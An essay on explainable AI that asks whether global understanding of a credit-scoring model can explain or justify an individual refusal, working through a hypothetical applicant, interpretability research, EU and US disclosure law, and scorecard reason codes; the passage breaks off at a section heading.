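# Can understanding a whole model justify its individual decisions?

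## What a model's builders may know and what a refused applicant may be owed

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Many of these models are built by machine learning, in which a training procedure sets the model's internal values from past data and nobody writes down the resulting rule. The people who build and check such a model want to know how it behaves in general, so that they can decide whether to rely on it, repair it or withdraw it. A person who loses out because of its output usually wants to know about that one decision. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make these models understandable, serves both groups, but someone who can explain a model may not be able to explain its individual decisions.

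Suppose a woman called Dana asks a bank for a loan of 15,000 dollars. The bank uses a neural network, a program built from many simple connected units, to estimate the probability that she will repay. The network takes in some forty items about her, including her income and a card debt of 6,000 dollars, and gives a probability of 0.76. The bank lends only above 0.80, so it refuses. It has tested the network on thousands of past loans and knows that income and existing debt weigh most across its customers. Its engineers have also worked out what some of the internal parts do. When Dana asks why the bank turned her down, it is not obvious that any of this knowledge answers her question.

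### Accounts of a model and accounts of one output

A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves across all its inputs or a stated population of them. A *local explanation* gives the reason for a particular output on a particular input. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) point out in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that global methods mostly report averages. One of their examples is the partial dependence plot, which for a model of house prices shows how the predicted price changes with the size of the house, averaged over location, age and number of bedrooms. The bank could plot predicted repayment against income in the same way. Dana's score need not follow that curve, because income might count for little among people with her debts, and the average would hide that.

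The most useful kind of account depends on who is asking. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, pair global methods with developers and validators such as auditors, and local methods with the staff who act on a model's outputs and the people affected. They name loan approvals as a case where someone has to justify a specific decision.

The most familiar local tools are *feature attribution* methods, which give each input a number for its influence on the output. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Dana's application, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results; the weights in the formula are the explanation. SHAP divides the gap between her score and an average score among her inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change in the inputs that would have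 changed the output, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been 5,000 dollars higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued for these in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that someone trains to copy the complicated model's outputs and then studies in its place. The *faithfulness* of any of these explanations is the degree to which it matches what the model computes, and none of the tools guarantees a faithful explanation.

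*Mechanistic interpretability* studies the internal parts of a trained network and how they compute its outputs. Its best-known product is the *circuit*, a set of internal parts said to carry out a given task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a piece of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges carry information between them. Researchers disagree about whether a circuit is a global or a local explanation. Dhar and colleagues classify circuit tracing as a global method and think it suits developers. Smart and Kasirzadeh treat mechanistic work as extending both kinds of explanation, which fits the research better, since a circuit's scope depends on the inputs researchers used to derive it.

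Mostly they have derived it from a task. They collect prompts that exercise one ability, such as completing a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something (the "indirect object" task), and look for the parts that matter across the whole collection. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, give the usual importance score for a connection *e* between two components:

a(e) = (1/|D|) × Σ [ L(model's output on q with e corrupted) − L(model's output on q) ]

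The sum runs over every prompt *q* in the collection *D*, and *L* measures performance. A connection's score is the average change in performance, over all the prompts, when its signal is replaced with the signal from a spoiled version of the prompt. The simplest methods then keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. Averaging is meant to reduce the influence of connections that score high only occasionally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components that recur in at least a chosen share of those circuits. Both procedures describe a population of inputs, so either can drop a part that mattered for one unusual prompt.

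A smaller body of work traces single outputs. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace parts of a language model with more readable components, then draw an "attribution graph" of the steps from one prompt to one output. In one example, the model completes the abbreviation of an invented body, the National Digital Analytics Group, by adding "DAG" after the N. The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes such graphs as only partly revealing the steps. Ameisen and colleagues also report that the weights that hold across many prompts are often less interpretable than the graph for a single prompt.

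Wu and Barez trace single outputs inside the original network, without using a substitute model. On average, 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a multiple-choice exam question. The small Llama model in their case studies has 386,713 connections, so 1.3% of them is about 5,000. Franco, Rohr and colleagues also work prompt by prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They found that the circuit GPT-2 uses for the indirect object task depends heavily on the order in which the names appear. All of these results are about language models and may not carry over to a bank's scoring network, which is a different sort of object.

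### Why anyone seeks the general account

None of this research was meant to help refused applicants. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for it on grounds of safety. A safe system has to behave acceptably even on inputs that nobody has tried. Testers cannot try every input, and they cannot predict from explanations of single outputs what the system will do with the next input. Kästner and Crook therefore conclude that safety requires understanding how the system works as a whole.

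Their main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers found that if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had given no warning of this. A local explanation could have correctly highlighted the label as the influential part of the picture, but it would not have shown why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers found the reason inside the network, in units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to the written word for it. Knowing this made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Similarly, a lender whose network treats a blank field as a sign of wealth wants to find out before the next thousand applications, and even many individual explanations may never reveal it.

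Kästner and Crook want a "holistic" explanation, one that captures the entire functional structure of a trained network. This is more than the literature usually means by a global explanation. A partial dependence plot, for example, is usually classified as global, but they say it comes nowhere near capturing that structure. Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in the image network InceptionV1. It spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and the researchers who found it understood it well enough to set the weights of a copy by hand and get very similar responses. That is a severe test of understanding, but it covers only one circuit in the early layers of one network. The example therefore gives a good reason to seek whole-system understanding but only modest evidence that anyone has it.

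Kästner and Crook's argument also leaves open whether understanding a whole model would explain its particular outputs. They accept that some methods are sufficient for explaining particular outputs, but object that these explanations do not add up to an understanding of the whole. With CLIP, understanding the model did explain one striking type of error, in which a paper label on an object led the model to misclassify it. Dana's application has forty ordinary entries and nothing like that label, so the CLIP result may not carry over to her case.

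### What the applicant may be asking for

"Why?" can be a request for several things, and the bank could grant some of them and withhold others. (The law settles part of what it must grant: European rules, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, include rights to certain explanations and to contest some automated decisions.)

Dana may want an *explanation*, in the narrow sense of a description of what caused the decision: "Your score fell below our cut-off mainly because of the 6,000 dollars of card debt on your file." Or she may want a *justification*, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. The bank would then have to say something like "With your income and debts, this loan carries more risk than we accept from anyone." *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts this distinction between explanation and justification from earlier work by Tajouri and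 colleagues. *Contestability* is the practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed if it is wrong: "If that debt is not yours, send us the statement, and an officer who can reverse the refusal will look at it." *Recourse* is advice on getting a different decision next time, and it assumes the present decision is correct: "Pay off 3,000 dollars and apply again in the spring."

The definitions in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) show the gap between cause and justification. The true facts about Dana are x, and the facts on her file are x̃. The real probability that a person with facts x repays is p(x), the model's estimate of it is p̂, and the cut-off is τ, here 0.80.

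- The *actual* decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend if p(x) > τ, which is what the bank would do with true facts and true probabilities.
- The *normatively correct* decision is to lend if Dana would in fact repay.

An explanation of the cause concerns only p̂ and x̃, so it can be perfectly faithful even if the file is wrong or the estimate is off. A justification has to concern p and x, and even then it may not show that the decision was right about Dana herself. If 0.76 is exactly right, 76 of every 100 people with her particulars would repay, and the bank refuses all 100. Each refusal keeps to the risk the bank has chosen to accept, but 76 of them turn away someone who would have repaid. *Case-level justification* means grounds that show a decision about one person to be right or at least permissible, and it matters which of the two the bank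 is claiming. "Correct" in these definitions means correct by the lender's own standards. The definitions do not address whether those standards are themselves right, so Dana could still argue, for instance, that 0.80 is too strict.

Each of the four can occur without the others. Suppose the card debt belongs to another customer with the same name. The bank can accurately trace the low score to that entry, so Dana has her explanation, but the refusal is indefensible. Now suppose the debt is hers, and a loan officer works through her papers by hand and finds that the repayments would break the bank's lending rules. The refusal has good grounds, although nobody may know what inside the network produced 0.76, which could have been something irrelevant. Recourse might get her a loan in the spring without settling whether she should have had one now. If the debt was never hers, following the advice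 to pay off 3,000 dollars would mean paying for the bank's error.

Contestability is the least clear case. Lyons, Velloso and Miller state in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) that it requires an explanation. That seems too strong. Dana could ask for a review, send in her bank statements and win without ever learning what went wrong, though many people in her place would not know what to send. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask instead for "information", which need not be an explanation. A statement that the model was very uncertain about Dana, for example, could help her case. They require evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, and stronger evidence to overturn the decision. A person cannot contest an input that nobody recorded, as *Record Sufficiency* observes, but even a good record does not create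 a right to contest or a procedure for doing so.

Huang and Grote also show why a lender cannot use one explanation for both recourse and contestability. When Dana seeks recourse, she accepts the decision and plans her next steps around it, which assumes that she and the lender will cooperate. Contesting the decision is adversarial, because she is looking back for an error that the lender may prefer not to find. She therefore needs different facts for each. "Had you been ten years younger, we would have approved the loan" is useless as advice, but it gives her strong grounds for complaint where the lender may not use age.

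The two philosophers use "justification" differently from how it is used above. They apply it only to the use of the model as a whole, asking whether the model is reliable and fair enough to deploy on everyone who applies. They note that Dishaw (2025) holds the opposite view, that justifying an algorithmic decision must include conveying the reasons for that particular decision. The disagreement is substantive, because if justifying a decision means only justifying the model, then a bank that has validated its model properly has already given Dana all the justification there is.

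Two questions therefore separate what the bank knows from what Dana wants to know. The first is whether general knowledge of a model entails the reasons for each decision. In a thin sense it can, since anyone who has the complete function and Dana's inputs can recompute the score of 0.76. But recomputing a score is not the same as giving a reason for it, and most of what institutions know about their models is far less than the complete function, consisting of averages, test results and perhaps a few circuits.

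If general knowledge of a model doesn't supply the reasons for a decision, can it take their place? Huang and Grote describe an arrangement that makes this plausible for the model as a whole. Experts produce the evidence that the model is reliable, and everyone else is assured that this evidence exists and meets proper standards, much as laypeople rely on science. Kästner and Crook also note that the public's trust in a technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply. But Dana could accept all of this about the bank's model and still maintain that the debt is not hers.

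## What the law requires to be said about one decision

Dana's bank would have to tell her different things in Vienna and in Chicago. In the European Union, her rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In the United States, they come from Regulation B, the federal rules on equal access to credit. The American rules are older and fairly specific, while the European ones are vague enough that from 2017 until 2025 lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether they entitled anyone to an explanation of an individual decision or only to a description of how the system works.

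Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must, under Article 22(3), at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, and Article 15(1)(h) lets people request it.

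The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital is not legally binding by itself.

### The dispute of 2017

After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a technical audience that it would create a "right to explanation", and the press took up the phrase. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, rejected the claim and distinguished two things that an organisation might explain. The first is *system functionality*, the logic and general working of the system, such as its criteria or decision trees. The second is a *specific decision*, including the reasons and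 individual circumstances behind it, such as how the model weighted a particular person's features. This legal distinction roughly matches the one between global and local explanation.

They also argued that an explanation given before a decision can only concern system functionality, because there is no decision yet to give reasons for. In their example of credit scoring, a lender can tell everyone in advance which types of data the system considers and what lenders use the score for. It has to wait until after the decision to tell an applicant her score, which of her data went into it and how much each counted.

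Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR required only an account of how a system functions, which they called a "right to be informed". The only sentence about explaining "the decision reached" was in a non-binding recital, and similar words in an earlier draft of the regulation were dropped, apparently on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, before any decision. Article 15 applies later, but its wording is the same, so they gave it the same meaning.

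They conceded that if a lender uses a simple or linear model and discloses it fully, an applicant could in principle predict the rationale of a specific decision in advance. So even on their view, the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision can disappear for some models.

Selbst and Powles replied later the same year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They thought both sides had focused too much on Article 22 and the recital, and had barely analysed the binding words "meaningful information about the logic involved". On their reading, information must be meaningful to the person it concerns, who presumably has no technical training, and must let her do something with it, at a minimum exercise her rights. If she wonders whether the lender discriminated against her, for example, she needs to understand the decision well enough to tell whether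 she has a legal claim. They left the form of the explanation open. They even opposed a fixed rule, like the one American lenders work under, that organisations must name the principal factors behind a decision, because it might exclude neural networks that someone could usefully explain in another way.

Selbst and Powles's most relevant argument is that, in many systems, anyone with a complete explanation of the system already knows everything about specific cases. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. It has no "case-specific decision rules", because the same rules decide every case. The model's logic and Dana's inputs therefore determine her result. They rejected the distinction between explanations given before and after a decision on the same grounds, since the bank could run Dana's data through the model and explain the result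 before it issued a decision. In theory, Dana could do this herself if the bank gave her the model.

The point about determinism is correct, but it depends heavily on the account being complete, and they agreed that the GDPR does not require a complete account. A partial account brings the difficulty back. They considered a test that reports the average importance of each feature, and conceded that it would explain a good amount to a typical person but "nothing at all to outliers", and Dana may be an outlier.

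Their conclusion depends on their definition of "meaningful". The right belongs to the individual, so an account that leaves an outlier unable to exercise her rights is not meaningful information for her, however informative it is to other people. They therefore found it hard to imagine a meaningful explanation of a system that gave no meaningful information about specific decisions. This follows from the definition and does not make any actual general account more informative. But if we accept the definition, an organisation cannot meet its duty to Dana with a general account that fails to cover her case.

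In *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Moerel and Storm (2018) described academic opinion as ranging from a limited right to information to a right to explanation. They added a third candidate, justification, in their subtitle. The courts have since dealt mostly with the choice between information and explanation.

### What the Court of Justice decided

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German agency that calculates people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. Without that ruling, the agency could have argued that it only calculated the score, and the lender that it only read the result, so the applicant might have had no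 right against either. The Court did not settle what anyone must tell the applicant.

That question came to the Court of Justice from Vienna in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, decided on 27 February. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

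The company had told CK very little. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" to arrive at her score. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. The company still provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna. There it emerged that the information she had received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had evidently treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

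The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value each factor received in her case, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company was also to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule, covering the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all of this.

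The Court of Justice reasoned that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of the right to information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), and that someone who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. The Court also used Recital 71 to interpret the binding text. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

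The Court's reading is much closer to Selbst and Powles's than to their opponents'. The Court found the right in the article they had pointed to, and it judged the information by what the person needs to do with it. But it did not accept that disclosing the whole system would be enough. Neither a complex mathematical formula, "such as an algorithm", nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

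That rejection matters for mechanistic interpretability. Suppose Dana's bank had a complete and faithful account of its network, including how much every component contributed to her 0.76. If the 2017 determinism argument is right, the bank would then know everything about her decision. But if it sent her that account, she would receive a detailed description of all the steps, which the Court of Justice called insufficient. The bank could still use what it knows to write a proper explanation. The Court also did not accept complexity as an excuse, so a bank that understands too little of its network to explain anything is in breach as well.

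According to the judgment, the person must learn at least enough about her own case to understand which of her personal data the organisation used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", words that are missing from the provisional English text of the judgment. The release is not binding, but the addition fits the rest of the judgment's reasoning, since a bare list of inputs would hardly help anyone contest a result.

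For profiling like CK's, the Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. If Dana's bank were in Vienna, it might write that it would have approved the loan if her card debt had been 3,000 instead of 6,000. The Court only permitted one national court to accept such an explanation, and did not claim that counterfactuals are always enough. The bank could find that figure by running altered copies of Dana's application through the network, without understanding the network's internal parts. If a national court accepts the result, the bank will have met its duty to explain the logic involved while knowing very little about it.

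The Vienna court had also worried about false explanations, with good reason given CK's apparently excellent score. It asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can check that the company really based the decision on it. The Court of Justice answered rather indirectly. It noted that the general right of access in Article 15(1) already lets people check whether their personal data are correct, and that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile on which the operator had acted. The company also had to explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it gave her. The phrase "actually applied" therefore makes faithfulness a legal requirement, but the Court did not give CK a separate right to the evidence she would need to test an explanation against the model.

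Trade secrets may keep some of that evidence from the applicant anyway. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. She may therefore receive less than the authority does, and the judgment leaves open whether the authority must also verify the explanation she receives.

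### Whether a general account could satisfy the judgment

A bank that wanted to rely on a general account could find some support in the Court of Justice's judgment. The phrase "procedure and principles" is general. The Court did not adopt the Vienna court's list of what CK might be owed, which included the influence of each variable on her rating and the reason for that specific rating. It also quoted official guidelines under which an organisation should find simple ways to explain the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. On the narrowest reading, the bank would owe Dana a clear description of how it scores applicants and the names of the data it used about her.

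Most of the judgment supports requiring an explanation of the individual decision. The organisation must explain the principles it actually applied to the person's data, and the right extends to the result. "Equal weighting" was a general statement about how Dun & Bradstreet's system treated its inputs. It was short and easy to understand, but CK still could not tell why the company had a very good score for her and had also reported her as a bad risk. The Court of Justice required the company to explain how it had obtained the assessment that led to the refusal.

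The better reading is that a general account can be part of the answer but has to be connected to the individual's case. Telling Dana that "across our customers, income and existing debt weigh most" would not be enough. She could not learn from it which of her forty items the bank used, and it may be untrue of her case. A short points table with her own points marked on it might well be enough, because she could see both the rule and how it was applied to her. With a neural network, the bank would have to add an explanation of her particular decision.

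The judgment requires the bank to explain its refusal so that Dana can contest it, but not to show that the refusal was right. If the card debt belongs to another customer, a letter that names the debt as decisive still meets the explanation requirement of Article 15(1)(h), and it gives Dana what she needs to get the refusal reversed.

### When a person decides with the model's help

Article 22 and the information rights tied to it cover decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means. If a loan officer weighs the 0.76 against Dana's papers and really does decide, the bank can argue that they do not apply. Having someone click "confirm" would not be enough. Selbst and Powles cite draft guidelines from the European data protection authorities under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. But many banks have officers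 with that authority, and applicants whose cases they decide would fall outside the GDPR duty.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must come from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, confirms that the right extends to decisions with a human in the loop. It also notes that the right excludes one group of Annex III systems, those that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure.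 The *provider*, which developed the system, has no duty to the person under this article. It must give the deployer the information the deployer needs in the instructions for use.

The deployer has to explain two things: what part the system played in reaching the decision, and what the decision's "main elements" were. A general account could cover much of the system's role. If a bank always refuses applicants who score below 0.80 and has an officer review the rest, it can give every applicant the same description and add only which of the two happened to their application. The main elements of the decision have to be specific to Dana, but it is less clear whether they include the reasons for her score of 0.76. A bank might argue that the score was one element and her papers another, and that setting out both explains the decision. But Recital 171 of the Act states that the explanation should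 give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a score without reasons gives them little basis for doing so.

Under Article 86(3), Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the guide's description of it as cumulative with the GDPR needs qualifying. For a fully automated refusal, Dana would therefore rely mainly on Article 15 of the GDPR, as the Court has interpreted it. Article 86 matters most where an officer was involved in the decision.

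### Whether Article 86 is in force

In 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems. These sections were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

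Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amending regulation changes no article between Articles 77 and 95, and its new timetable does not mention Article 86 or Chapter IX, which contains it.

A refused applicant may still find it hard to use the right in Article 86. The right depends on the system being "high-risk", and the rules for that classification are in Article 6, which is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

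The revised Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. It makes the Act apply to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. This limit covers the whole Act except its prohibited practices, and deployers, such as banks, are operators. Read literally, it exempts a bank from Article 86 for any scoring system that enters service before 2 December 2027, until the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One could argue for a narrower exemption because the recital on this grace period is mostly about selling further units of an existing system and the obligations of providers, but the wording of the article favours the bank.

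Article 13, which requires the provider to supply proper instructions for use, is in a postponed section of the Act. A bank that bought its model could therefore owe Dana an explanation before the provider has any duty under the Act to help with it.

The same amending regulation does not change the GDPR. Its title lists the three laws it amends, which concern AI, civil aviation and machinery. But it is part of a package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025, and in another part the Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR. Anyone relying on the exact wording of Article 22 should check whether that proposal has become law.

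### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty with more detailed rules. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a lender that turns down a completed application has 30 days to send the applicant an *adverse action notice*. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to receive them. The lender cannot just say that the refusal followed from its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. Dana's bank therefore could not just write that she scored 0.76 and needed 0.80, although that is true and is in one sense why it refused her.

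*Comment for 1002.9* is the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation. The lender must give the principal reasons, and they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the agency thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

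A bank cannot meet this duty by naming the factors that weigh most across all its customers. It can still use information about other applicants, because the comment allows it to select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points with average points.

The lender has to say very little about each factor. According to the CFPB, it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. If the system scored the age of the applicant's car and that was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must write "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. The requirement to name the actual cause of a refusal is thus strict, but it hardly addresses whether that cause was a good one.

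A lawful notice to Dana might describe the debt only as "amount owed on credit cards." It would not have to state the figure of 6,000 dollars or how much less she would have needed to owe. If the debt belongs to a customer with the same name, the notice at least points her to the right part of her file, but she would have to find the mistake herself, probably by asking for her credit report. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the bank to tell her if it relied on outside information such as a credit report. The CFPB is clear that this disclosure does not replace the specific reasons. A lender that refused someone over unpaid debts in a credit report has to name the unpaid debts. The same Act also makes the lender disclose the key factors behind a credit score, but it cannot give those factors in place of its own reasons for refusing.

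The comment also covers lenders that combine a model with human judgement. The reasons have to come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. If Dana fails the network's scoring, the bank must name factors that the network scored. If she passes the scoring but an officer refuses her, the bank must name factors that the officer considered. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses her after further review, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the review.

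A lender therefore may not report a better reason than the one it acted on. If the network refuses Dana and an officer later finds good grounds for the refusal in her papers, the bank cannot put those grounds in the notice as though it had acted on them. The law requires the bank to explain why it refused her, even when it could justify the refusal on other grounds.

The CFPB's comment does not exempt models that are hard to understand. In Circular 2022-03, the agency had told lenders that they could not use the complexity of their algorithms to excuse missing or vague reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it had warned them against picking an item from the official sample form that did not reflect the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lenders lost a clear statement of how the agency read the rule,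 and they may now expect less enforcement. Their duty has not changed, because it comes from the regulation, and the official interpretation still requires them to disclose "the actual reasons for denial".

### The duties compared

None of these duties requires a lender to prove that its decision about Dana was right. Article 22(3) of the GDPR comes closest, because a bank that has to let her contest a refusal may end up defending it. If the bank justifies the individual decision at all, it does so during that challenge, and the statements the law requires beforehand mainly help her begin it.

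| Duty | General account of the model | Facts of the case | Grounds showing the result was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as the Court of Justice reads it | Yes, in plain terms, but not enough alone | Yes: which of the person's data the organisation used, and how it reached the result | No |
| GDPR Article 15(1), general right of access | No | Yes: the data on file, including a credit profile | No |
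| GDPR Article 22(3) | No | No set statement; the person can obtain human intervention and put their own facts | Not expressly, though contesting the decision may bring them out |
| AI Act Article 86, role of the AI system | Yes, for the most part | Partly: the role it had in this decision | No |
| AI Act Article 86, main elements of the decision | No | Yes, though perhaps not the reasons for the score | Not expressly |
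| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | No | Yes: the principal factors, without their values or how they counted | No |

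## When an account of the whole model yields the reasons for each decision

Selbst and Powles were right that a complete account of a deterministic model settles every individual result, but getting from a result to the reasons for it takes more. An account of the whole model supplies them only if four conditions hold:

- The account is complete. It covers every factor and combination of factors, for every applicant, along with any rule outside the model that can settle the decision.
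- It is exact, meaning that it describes what the model computes and does not approximate it.
- It is simple enough for someone to apply it to one case and see what each input did.
- The lender knows which inputs the model received in that case.

Dana's bank knows the inputs, but its averages and test results are far from a complete account of the model. A traditional scorecard can meet all four conditions, so it is the kind of model for which general knowledge is most likely to explain a single refusal.

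### A scorecard that meets every condition

Scorecards built with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had become the industry standard by the 1990s. Regulated retail lenders still mostly use them, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

Suppose Dana applies to a second lender, which gives points for four factors and lends if the total is 200 or more. Two of the factors are utilisation, the share of her card limits that she has used, and inquiries, the recent checks on her credit file. She scores 185.

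| Factor | Dana | Average, applicants just over the mark | Dana's shortfall | Average, all applicants | Dana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 90 | 80 | none (10 above) | 95 | 5 |
| Utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of history | 35 | 40 | 5 | 70 | 35 |
| Inquiries | 40 | 37 | none (3 above) | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 185 | 202 | 17 | 260 | 75 |

Although the lender knows everything about this model, it still has to decide which factors to name in the notice that American law requires. The CFPB's official interpretation describes two methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

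Dana's largest shortfall is 25 points on utilisation when she is compared with applicants who only just passed, but 35 points on length of history when she is compared with all applicants. The lender may use either method, or any other that gives results substantially similar to one of them. Two lenders with the same card and the same applicant could therefore lawfully list different reasons first.

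Payment history might well be the most important factor overall. If its points vary far more between applicants than the points for any other factor, it will decide most refusals and rank first globally. But Dana has 10 more points for payment history than the typical applicant who just passed, so citing the ranking, though it is accurate, would give her the wrong reason for her refusal.

The comparison with people who just passed seems better for explaining a refusal. The average applicant has 260 points, 60 more than needed, so a gap from that average may have nothing to do with failing. People with credit histories nearly as short as Dana's got their loans. The comparison with all applicants shows where her file is unusual, which is useful but doesn't quite answer her question.

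Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither method compares Dana with the pass mark itself. A counterfactual explanation does. She needs 15 more points, and she could get them by raising her utilisation score from 20 to 35. If the card gives as many as 105 points for payment history, she could also get them there, on a factor where she already beats the people who just passed. Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons are meant to show an applicant what the lender held against her, while a counterfactual is meant to show her the easiest change that would get her a pass. They also warn that choosing what to disclose gives the lender a good deal of power over her.

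*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes it as common practice to compare a refused applicant with someone who has the maximum or nearly the maximum value on every factor, and suggests that medians would be more reasonable. A lender could also compare the applicant with the nearest point at which it would have approved her. This comparison is the most favourable to her, but the point differs between applicants, which makes the method hard to explain to customers.

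Even among applicants who just passed, the choice of comparison group can change which factor matters most. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of their credit limits. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then switched to passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their limits on average. Revolving credit became the leading factor, although neither the model nor the application had changed.

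A lender cannot learn which comparison to use by studying the model further. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a lender has to justify the choice by what the explanation claims and what it is for. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in these notices, and found that the purpose and form of the notice supported some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. A fully known model gives Dana a complete list of her points, but which of them count as "the reasons" depends on whom the lender compares her with.

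### Accounts that leave out combinations
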